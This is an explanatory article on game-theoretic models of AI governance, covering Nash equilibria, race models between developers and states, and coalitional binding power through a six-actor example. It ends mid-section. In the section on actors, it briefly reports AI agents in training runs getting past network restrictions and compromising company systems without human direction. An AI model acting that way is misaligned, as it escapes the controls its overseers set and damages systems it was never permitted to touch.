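# Game-theoretic models of AI governance with many actors, coalitions and unequal binding power

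## Actors, games and the example used throughout

Game-theoretic models of AI governance describe mathematically how companies, governments and other organisations affect one another's decisions about building and controlling artificial intelligence. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, contracts and working habits through which people steer that activity. Game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded with a 1944 book, is the branch of mathematics that studies situations where the result depends on the choices of several decision makers, each with its own aims.

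The approach appeals to people who study frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) because no one organisation sets its pace. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how the heads of the largest companies in the field said publicly in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. It argues that a company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Whether that holds depends on what the rivals want, how they would respond, and who could stop them. Writing these down as a game makes them precise enough to check whether the conclusion follows.

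### What a game is

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gave the standard definition of a game. There are n players, each with a finite list of strategies. Each player i also has a payoff function p_i, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies the players might choose. A player's payoff therefore depends on what everyone does, which distinguishes a game from an ordinary decision.

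A payoff measures how much a player values a result, and can reflect profit, safety, prestige or votes. A strategy is a plan for every situation in which the player might have to choose. A government's strategy could be to do nothing until some developer passes a certain level of capability, then order a halt. In the basic set-up, every player also knows who the others are, what they can do and how they value each result, and knows that the others know it too. This condition fails when companies keep their progress secret. In 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to model such cases by having chance first assign each player some private information, though this makes the calculations harder.

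A best reply is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff against the strategies the others have chosen. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the rest, so no player gains by changing its strategy alone. In symbols, a combination s is an equilibrium if p_i(s) ≥ p_i(s; r_i) for every player i and every alternative strategy r_i, where (s; r_i) means that player i switches to r_i and everyone else keeps the same strategy.

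*Non-Cooperative Games* (van Damme, 2014), a survey of the field, illustrates the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is the best reply either way, and the same is true for the column player, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each. Both would prefer to cooperate together and get 3 each. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto-inefficient, which means that some other outcome would make at least one player better off and none worse off.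 Neither player has a reason to switch to cooperation alone, because doing so would lower that player's payoff from 1 to 0.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Without randomising, there is no equilibrium in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, because the loser would always gain by switching. Nash's proof takes any combination of strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards choices that would give that player a higher payoff. This adjustment is a continuous map from the set of combinations into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination unchanged. At that combination, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

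A game can also have several equilibria. In van Damme's version of the stag hunt, each of two players chooses between a safe action, which gives X whatever the other does, and a risky action, which gives 4 if both take it and 0 if only one does. For any X between 0 and 4, the game has an equilibrium in which both play safe and another in which both take the risk. Both prefer the second, but a player who doubts that the other will take the risk has reason to play safe. An assurance game, in which each player does best to hold back if the others do, has the same structure, with holding back as the risky action.

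The usual reason for expecting players to reach an equilibrium is weaker when a game has more than one. Nash argued that perfectly rational players who know the theory's answer will conform to it only if it is an equilibrium, and van Damme points out that this argument works only if the theory gives a single answer. Nash also argued that people who play a game many times learn to play an equilibrium. That argument fits frontier AI poorly, because a handful of companies face the largest decisions roughly once.

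### Promises that bind and promises that do not

Game theorists distinguish "non-cooperative" from "cooperative" games, but the names are misleading, because players in a non-cooperative game may cooperate and players in a cooperative game may be entirely selfish. According to van Damme, the two differ in what players may do. In a non-cooperative model, a promise or contract binds only if the rules of the game provide for it. Any other agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it without being compelled from outside. In a cooperative model, players can negotiate, form groups and pay one another, and an outside mechanism enforces their agreements at no cost. Nash imagined coalitions "enforced by an umpire". With an umpire, the prisoner's dilemma is easy to solve, since both players sign a contract to cooperate and get 3 each.

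Von Neumann and Morgenstern built the cooperative theory because they thought the choice of allies matters most in games with more than two players. Nash considered non-cooperative models more fundamental, because a modeller can always write the bargaining as moves in a larger game. Van Damme accepts this in principle but warns that the larger game may be too complicated to give any insight.

*Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2009) defines a coalition as an agreement among some of the players to act as a single entity. Cooperative theorists assign a value v(S) to each coalition S and mostly ignore who does what inside it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares game theory with reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), describes that value as a binding agreement about what the coalition can guarantee.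 In the most common kind of model, v(S) depends only on the members of S. Saad and colleagues contrast this with games in which the value also depends on how the outsiders group themselves. With five players, for example, the coalition of players 1, 2 and 3 may be worth one amount if players 4 and 5 act separately and another if they join forces. The distinction is useful in AI governance because a group of cautious developers may be in a different position when its rivals pool their research than when they compete with one another.

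A stripped-down version, the simple game, assigns each coalition the value 1 if it can bring about the result in question and 0 if it cannot. Power indices use such games to measure how often an actor's joining turns a failing coalition into a successful one.

Neither family fits all of AI governance. Inside a country, a government or court can enforce promises, though at some cost, so two companies under the same law can make binding agreements. No body has comparable authority between countries. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly write that governments can regulate only within their borders and that a contract binds only those who sign it. A sensible model therefore has to specify, for each pair of actors, whether a promise between them is binding.

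### Who the actors are

An actor is a party whose choices enter the model. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, hosted by the Institute for Law & AI, defines "key" actors as those whose decisions shape the outcomes of advanced AI, either directly or by strongly affecting others' decisions. Many parties could fit this definition. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted a network of about 9,700 organisations from over 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. Dropping the organisations that appeared rarely left 4,520. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) use 34 roles in *GPS-Bench*, a test of how well language models forecast the effects of policies, and give each role 15 possible kinds of action, such as complying, lobbying, litigating or funding. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, Zhang, Yue and Fang (2023)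 model only two players, a regulator and an AI company.

Models that people solve by hand tend to have few players, because even 34 players with two choices each produce about 17 billion combinations. As of late 2026, modellers draw mostly on the following actors.

- Developers, the companies that build frontier models, want commercial return and a place at the frontier. Each can slow or stop its own work, but not a rival's.
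- Governments want security and economic growth, and they also depend on the companies they regulate for services and taxes. They can legislate, spend and refuse to buy, but their laws reach only as far as their borders.
- Regulators, the agencies that apply the law, want to limit the risks of AI without discouraging innovation, in Zhang and colleagues' formulation. They can set rules and punish breaches, within the powers a legislature has given them.
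- Suppliers of chips and computing capacity want sales. They can raise prices or refuse to deliver, and the customers that depend on them most have the least room to object.
- Investors want returns and can withhold money. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that, at present, capital mostly rewards speed.
- Auditors and independent evaluators have a reputation for accuracy to protect. They can inspect and warn, but in most cases they cannot stop anything.
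- Users want systems that are useful and do not harm them. They can adopt a system, refuse it, or pay the cost of checking it.
- Standard-setting bodies, international organisations, campaign groups and the media want to influence the rules or the public's view of them. Their main tools are technical norms, negotiation and publicity.

The smaller players on this list can matter more than their formal powers suggest. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide repeatedly whether to adopt AI systems and whether to keep monitoring them, while developers choose between safe and unsafe products. In the long run, either users stay away and developers offer unsafe systems, unsafe systems spread widely, or safe systems spread widely. The last outcome requires penalties for unsafe behaviour that exceed the extra cost of safety, and monitoring that is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally.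 A regulator alone does not produce it in this model. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) uses game theory to analyse the media, another actor without formal authority.

The same organisation often has several roles. Cen and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider that also trains its own models and distributes applications, and they record circular arrangements in which companies invest in one another. In a model, "supplier" and "developer" may therefore be one player with one payoff function, and a chip maker that owns shares in a developer has different incentives from one that does not.

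*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) counts certain advanced AI systems as a fourth societal actor beside people, the state and enterprises. It bases this on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants, deciding loans and coordinating logistics with minimal human involvement, and takes no position on whether they are conscious. The incidents at OpenAI between May and July 2026 lend the idea some support. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that AI agents in internal training and evaluation runs got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the individual steps. But a player in a game needs a payoff function, and nobody can yet write one for an AI system with much confidence. Zhang and colleagues treat AI as something that companies make and regulators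 constrain, and the example below does the same.

### The running example

Six actors are enough to show most of the difficulties. Two developers, A1 and A2, work in country A, and one developer, B1, works in country B. The governments of A and B are also actors, as is K, a chip supplier in a third country.

| Actor | Location | Whom it can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A1 | Country A | Itself |
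| Developer A2 | Country A | Itself |
| Developer B1 | Country B | Itself |
| Government A | Country A | A1 and A2 |
| Government B | Country B | B1 |
| Supplier K | A third country | B1, by withholding chips |

A developer either races, which means developing as fast as it can, or shows restraint, which means keeping to a level or pace that people judge safe. It may show restraint by choice or because another actor has binding power over it, meaning that actor can rule out its choices or make them not worth taking. The joint outcome is safe only if A1, A2 and B1 all show restraint.

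Suppose that every actor has two choices: a developer races or holds back, a government orders restraint or does not, and K delivers chips to B1 or does not. The six actors' choices then give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Country A is safe if its government orders restraint, which covers four of the country's eight combinations, or if both developers hold back without an order, which adds a fifth. B1 races only if it chooses to, government B gives no order and K delivers the chips, so it holds back in seven of eight combinations. The outcome is therefore safe in 5 × 7 = 35 of the 64 combinations. The probability of a safe outcome depends on the payoffs, which the set-up has not yet fixed. For example, if government A orders restraint but nobody restrains B1, which chooses to race, then A1 and A2 stop and the outcome is still unsafe.

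This setup is heavily simplified. Real restraint comes in degrees, people disagree about which pace is safe, and real orders are not fully obeyed. The example also assumes that every actor sees what the others do, so nobody races in secret, and it includes only three developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that an agreement among the leading companies does not bind the rest, and that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), there is no longer a company in which to place a supervisor.

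The example's most generous assumption is K's position. K decides for itself, B1 has no other source of chips, and nobody retaliates. Le and colleagues use a real case that looks different, the October 2022 export controls, with which the United States barred sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. There, a government made the decision and the suppliers had to accept it. Chipmakers lobbied to change the thresholds, manufacturers and allied countries rearranged their supply, and China responded with controls of its own. The example simplifies K's position to make it easier to reason about, so conclusions that rest on it deserve caution.

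The set-up raises two questions. The first is what joint outcome results when each of the six actors pursues its local objective, meaning what it tries to achieve for itself, while some can overrule others. The second is whether any one actor can secure the whole system. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that none can in AI development, where there are many independent actors and their number is growing, but whether a well-placed government or supplier could do so remains in dispute.

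## Local objectives and how they produce a race

The outcome that the six actors produce together depends on their local objectives, which are expressed as payoff functions. A developer's payoff function might weigh revenue and a place at the frontier against the risk of a disaster that would hurt the company too.

An actor's local objective differs from the values it states publicly, which belong in the payoff function only to the extent that they change what the actor does. The local objective also differs from social welfare, which counts the effects on everyone, including people who make no choice in the game but would be harmed by an accident.

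Modellers often assume that companies want only profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this an abstraction, because the people who run, finance and staff companies often care how their products affect others. They still use it for much of their analysis. Other motives mostly favour caution, so leaving them out gives something like a worst case. Askell et al. also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can encourage them to become so. They think many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, but competition pulls them away from it. A company can therefore sincerely call for caution and still race.

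### Three developers and three kinds of harm

We assume for now that neither government orders restraint and that K delivers its chips, so only A1, A2 and B1 have a decision to make. A developer gains 2.5 by racing and nothing by restraint. Racing also does harm, which can build up in several ways.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer classified the ways individual contributions combine to produce a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who provides it. Under the additive rule, the benefit depends on the total contribution. Under the weakest-link rule, it depends on the smallest contribution, as with a sea wall that protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, it depends on the largest, as when one team finds a vaccine that everyone can use. AI safety is a public good, and restraint is a contribution to it.

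The table gives one developer's payoff in three versions of the example, one for each rule. In the additive game, each developer that races lowers every developer's payoff by 1, including its own. In the weakest-link game, everyone loses 3 if anyone races. In the best-shot game, everyone loses 3 only if all three race, perhaps because a single careful developer would find a safety method and share it.

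| Other developers racing | Additive: restrain | Additive: race | Weakest-link: restrain | Weakest-link: race | Best-shot: restrain | Best-shot: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| One | −1 | 0.5 | −3 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Two | −2 | −0.5 | −3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In every version of the game, each developer gets −0.5 if all three race and 0 if all three hold back, so comparing these two outcomes cannot show which version the developers are in. The versions differ in what happens to a developer that acts alone.

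In the additive game, racing raises a developer's payoff by 1.5 whatever the others do, because it gains 2.5 and bears only 1 of the harm it causes. All three therefore race and end up at −0.5 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Each additional racer also lowers the other two developers' payoffs by 1 each, so the three developers' combined payoff falls by 0.5, not counting harm to the public. A developer would hold back only if it gave its rivals' losses more than three-quarters of the weight it gives its own.

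In the weakest-link game, a developer that races alone gets −0.5 and would have done better to hold back. But if either of the other two races, holding back yields −3 and racing yields −0.5. The game has two equilibria, one in which all three developers hold back and one in which all three race, so it is an assurance game. A developer does better to hold back only if it thinks there is more than a five-sixths chance (about 83%) that both others will. If it treats their choices as independent, it has to be about 91% sure of each.

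The best-shot game has three equilibria, and in each, one developer holds back while the other two race and collect 2.5. Every developer wants someone to hold back but would rather it be another developer.

The game the developers are playing therefore depends on how risks combine. A single company releasing a dangerous model may be enough to harm everyone, which resembles the weakest-link rule. Disruption to the job market may grow with the number of companies pushing automation, which is closer to the additive rule. The running example uses a weakest-link rule, since safety requires A1, A2 and B1 to all show restraint.

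The weakest-link game can also produce a race if one developer values racing more than the others do. Suppose racing is worth 3.5 to B1 and still 2.5 to the others. B1 now gets 0.5 by racing alone, so it races whatever the others do. A1 and A2 then get −3 if they hold back and −0.5 if they race, so they race too.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows that this result is general when rivals also compete for a prize. In the model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, but past some unknown level of looseness the technology destroys everyone. A player with looseness x wins the prize with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players, where α measures how decisive an advantage is. A player twice as loose as its only rival wins two times in three if α = 1 and eight times in nine if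 α = 3.

A player stricter than its least strict rival falls behind without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of caution. Whether a given level can be sustained depends only on the player that values winning most. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, and if α is large enough it is the only one, even when every player values the prize far less than it fears the catastrophe. Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods and argued that players would naturally settle on the best equilibrium. Polborn notes that they are certain to do so if they choose in sequence and can see earlier choices. However, competition for a prize can remove the good equilibrium.

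Polborn also finds that two rivals are the worst case, because in a larger field a little extra strength is less likely to change who wins. His condition for a safe level to last supports this only if the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe. The condition compares the safety lost by loosening further with a measure of competitive pressure. When the prize is worth half the loss, adding a third player lowers that pressure from 0.100α to 0.095α. When the prize is worth twice the loss, adding a third player raises it from 0.25α to 0.27α.

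### Safety, capability and enmity

The literature on AI races began with a different rule for harm, in which only the winner's choice of safety level counts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

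A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much capability matters. When μ is small, capability hardly matters and a team can win by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, every team chooses full safety.

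Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where each team knows every team's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

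Information raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners will benefit them. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation, while a team that knows it is weak will gamble by cutting safety. When everything is public, the leader needs only enough of a margin over the runner-up to make overtaking unattractive, so its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e. A close race therefore makes even the best team reckless. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. With three teams, halving e brings the risk down to 0% with no information, 25% when each team knows only its own capability, and 32% when everything is public.

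Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but when enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), states that learn about their rivals may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Public information is less risky than private information in that model unless small leads decide the race. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought teams were close to ignorance even about themselves, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. That is less plausible in a market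 where companies publish test scores with each new model.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In Armstrong's model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow it to be worse and ask when a state would do better to pause work on superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

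Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. Four variables describe their situation:

- The capability gap Δ is 0 when the states are level and grows with the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage W runs from 0, where losing to a safe rival is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence C falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be larger than that.
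- Technological uncertainty σ measures how far luck, as opposed to the capability gap, decides who wins.

A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and his co-authors base this figure on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. They acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain.

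If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ = 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, so a racer that starts level with a pausing rival wins 82% of the time.

A state with a pausing rival has to weigh two things. Racing improves its chance of winning, and each point of improvement is worth W. But if it wins, there is a probability of 1 − s that a gain of 1 turns into a loss of C. Let L be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Pausing is then the better reply if

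C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

If the rival is racing, the state should pause only if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

The laggard has the larger L, so it takes a worse catastrophe to make it pause. These thresholds combine to produce four "worlds". In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both to race. In Trust, there are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, as in an assurance game. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give the following ranges for C.

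| Capability gap Δ | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | none | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

Two evenly matched states can sustain a pause if they think losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. They will pause without trusting each other only if they think it is nearly nine times as bad. More uncertainty or a smaller prize makes pausing easier. Doubling the uncertainty σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16, and reducing the prize W to 0.7 lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91.

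These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that states can only race or pause. With two evenly matched states and C = 3, neither gains by racing at a 15% risk, which would cut its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.33. But a state that accepted a 3% risk would get 0.506, slightly more than by pausing, because a little speed gives it a useful advantage at little danger. Mutual pausing is safe from every small shortcut only if C is at least 4. Roussel and his co-authors suggest adding an intermediate option in future work and expect it to be rational only in a narrow zone, but in their formulas it undermines the pause over a large part of the Trust range.

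The 15% figure also sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. Lowering it to 5% raises the cost needed to sustain a pause between equals from 1.59 to 2.93. The formulas also assume that one state always wins the prize, even when both pause, so in the model a pause is slow but perfectly safe development. The model does not include a payoff for a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, which is what a lasting moratorium would mean.

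Roussel and his co-authors also limit the model to two players, which they defend by pointing out that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. They expect that more players would make pausing rational less often. In the running example, country A is a single player only if its government can hold back both A1 and A2. Otherwise A1 may race against A2 even though both governments would prefer a pause. If a loser kept working after the race ended, as the paper admits it might, the danger would no longer depend only on the winner's caution, and the weakest-link rule would apply again.

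The paper argues that a pause is becoming more likely, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes since 2023 as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Most of these are stated values, which show that people worry about AI but are weaker evidence that any government has changed its payoffs enough to give up a lead.

### The size of the prize and the number of rivals

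*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, reduces two countries' choice of whether to accelerate development to one inequality. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to build it gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both develop at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If one accelerates alone, the slower one is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk.

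A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, there are two equilibria, and both countries prefer the one in which they go slowly. Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so the gain is 2. With c = 1, a country gets 6 if both go slowly, 7 if it accelerates alone and 5 if both accelerate, so both accelerate. With c = 3, it gets 6 if both go slowly, 5 if it accelerates alone and 3 if both accelerate, so going slowly together is stable.

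In the RAND model, harm follows the weakest-link rule, since c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A prisoner's dilemma can still result because of the prize. In the three-developer example, each racer gains 2.5 even if everyone races. In the RAND model, acceleration by one country cancels the other's advantage, so when both race they gain nothing and still suffer c. When the prize consists mainly of being ahead of others, restraint is stable only if the weakest-link risk is larger than the private advantage. The version of the RAND model with repeated choices adds the returns that countries earn along the way.

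In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each company divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same industry resources are spread over more companies, each spends a larger share on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, extra rivals made everyone more careful. Each player there chose only how strictly to limit its technology, and having more rivals reduced what it could gain by loosening those limits.

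In the same paper, companies expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size, beyond which they expect to lose but race anyway. In an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win. The same reasoning applies in the additive game, where a developer facing two racing rivals gets −0.5 by racing and −2 by holding back. It therefore races, even though the result is worse than if nobody had started.

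This also gives companies a reason to ask for rules that bind the whole industry. In the additive game, each developer would vote for an enforced ban on racing but would race without one. In the Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita makes a similar point about executives who warn of the dangers of AI while investing billions in it.

In this model, more money per company always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces safety only above a critical number of competitors. With fewer competitors, extra resources can pay for more safety work, so a limit on computing power could reduce safety in a concentrated market.

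### Whether the race is always a prisoner's dilemma

People often argue for building advanced AI quickly on the grounds that if one country or company does not build it, a worse one will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes that claim.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* makes a more systematic case for the claim. It argues that AI development meets five conditions that together create a coordination failure ordinary remedies will not fix. The conditions are that (1) there are several independent actors, (2) each chooses between two options, one of which harms the other actors, (3) the harmful option is better for the actor choosing it whatever the others do, (4) everyone would prefer that all cooperate, and (5) something makes agreements hard to enforce.

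The additive game meets the first four conditions, and the fifth holds between A and B because no authority covers both. The weakest-link game fails the third condition, since racing alone lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5. The argument therefore depends on showing that racing benefits a developer whatever its rivals do. The paper cites the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence that competition overrides restraint, since both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But drones mainly harm the enemy, whereas the dispute is about AI systems that their own makers might lose control of.

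*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing undermine themselves. Those reasons assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If so, a race would threaten states' survival by increasing the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, or assurance game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

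*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about danger, using a continuous-time model of investment in which waiting has a value of its own. In this model, a greater catastrophe widens the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which actors deploy despite expecting to lose by it. States prefer a slim chance of surviving as the first to arrive over certain doom as the follower. In Roussel's model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, it wins safely. The result depends on whether a state's own restraint reduces the danger it faces. If the rival will race regardless and disaster would strike both, the size of the disaster hardly affects the choice.

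The size of the prize is just as uncertain. Askell and her co-authors point out that being first is often a disadvantage in business, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. AI development may also have no finishing line, in which case companies compete to stay ahead and no one wins permanently. Both would make A − B smaller and restraint easier to sustain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to quantify this by separating the incentive created by the contest from companies' preference for early returns and from the share of the hazard that falls on others. It also describes a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms race indefinitely if the risk is low and do not race if it is high.

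What would stop a race depends on which game the actors are playing. In the weakest-link game, good evidence that A1 and A2 are holding back is enough to make B1 hold back too. In the additive game, B1 would still gain 1.5 by racing even with the same evidence, so someone would have to change its payoffs or take the choice away from it.

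## Binding power, or who can make whom comply

Stopping B1 from racing in the additive game takes binding power. The six actors have very different amounts of it, and some have it only jointly. For example, A1 and A2 can keep country A safe together, but neither can alone. A measure of binding power therefore has to cover groups as well as single actors.

### What each coalition can guarantee

Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, describe the power of groups with an effectivity function. They had in mind committees whose members vote in blocs, but it applies to any game. For every coalition T and every set of outcomes B, the function specifies whether T can force the outcome to lie in B, meaning that its members have a combination of choices that leads to an outcome in B whatever the outsiders do.

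A coalition has more control when it can force the outcome into a smaller set. Every coalition can force the outcome into the set of all possible outcomes, which by itself gives it no power. A coalition that can force a single outcome decides the result alone.

In the running example, an outcome is a list of the developers that race. With three developers, there are eight possible outcomes, from no one racing to all three racing. The table gives the guarantees that some of the coalitions can offer. The last two rows give only the guarantee that no smaller group could offer.

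| Coalition | What it can guarantee | Outcomes that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A1 holds back | 4 of 8 |
| Government A | A1 and A2 hold back | 2 of 8 |
| A1 and A2 | A1 and A2 hold back | 2 of 8 |
| B1, government B or K, each alone | B1 holds back | 4 of 8 |
| Government A and K | All three hold back | 1 of 8 |
| Government A and A1 | A1 races | 4 of 8 |
| B1, government B and K together | B1 races | 4 of 8 |

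A1 can guarantee that it holds back but not that it races, because government A may order it to stop. B1 cannot guarantee that it races either, because government B or K may stop it. Government B, K and B1 can each guarantee B1's restraint and nothing else, so the function treats the state, the chip seller and the company itself as interchangeable.

### Securing the safe outcome and spoiling it

Of the eight outcomes, only the one in which nobody races is safe. A coalition has the power to secure safety if it can force that outcome, and the power to prevent it if it can ensure that one of the other seven occurs.

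The difference is largest when the governments stay out and K delivers its chips, so that the three developers alone decide. Any one of them can then prevent the safe outcome by racing, while all three are needed to secure it. Once the governments and K can act, government A can stop A1 or A2 from racing, and either government B or K can stop B1. The smallest coalitions that can be certain of preventing the safe outcome are therefore government A with A1, government A with A2, and B1 with government B and K.

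Nobody can secure the safe outcome alone either. A sufficient coalition, one that can secure the safe outcome, has to keep country A safe through its government or through A1 and A2 together. It also has to restrain B1 through government B, K or B1 itself. The two routes in country A and the three for B1 give six minimal sufficient coalitions, meaning that none of them can lose a member and still succeed:

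- government A and government B
- government A and K
- government A and B1
- A1, A2 and government B
- A1, A2 and K
- A1, A2 and B1

Any larger coalition that contains one of these is also sufficient, which brings the total to 35 of the 64 possible coalitions. This matches the earlier count of safe combinations because a coalition secures the outcome by having every member choose restraint. A coalition can spoil the outcome exactly when the actors outside it are not sufficient, which is true of 29 coalitions.

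That count slightly favors securing safety over spoiling it, but it leaves out how much each coalition has to do. Every member of a sufficient coalition has to act, usually to its own disadvantage, whereas a spoiling coalition mostly needs inaction. Government A and A1 can spoil the outcome without speaking to each other if A1 races and the government does nothing. Government A and K can secure safety only if the government slows its own companies and K gives up sales.

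Every sufficient coalition also shares at least one member with every spoiling coalition. If A1, A2 and K want to secure safety, but government A and A1 together would spoil it, the result depends on A1, which both groups need.

The example has no veto player, because no actor belongs to all six minimal sufficient coalitions. Government A comes closest, since it belongs to 28 of the 35 sufficient coalitions. The other seven all contain both A1 and A2, so each of these developers becomes a veto player if government A refuses to order restraint. If government A controlled K, it could secure the safe outcome alone, though people disagree about whether any real government is in that position.

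### Command, veto, denial and threat

The effectivity function specifies who can bind whom, but not how. Actors bind one another by commanding, vetoing, denying an input or threatening, and each method fails in different circumstances.

Government A binds A1 and A2 by command. It orders them to hold back and has police and courts to make them obey. A command requires authority over the target, which usually ends at the border. It also requires information, since a government cannot enforce an order against work it does not know about.

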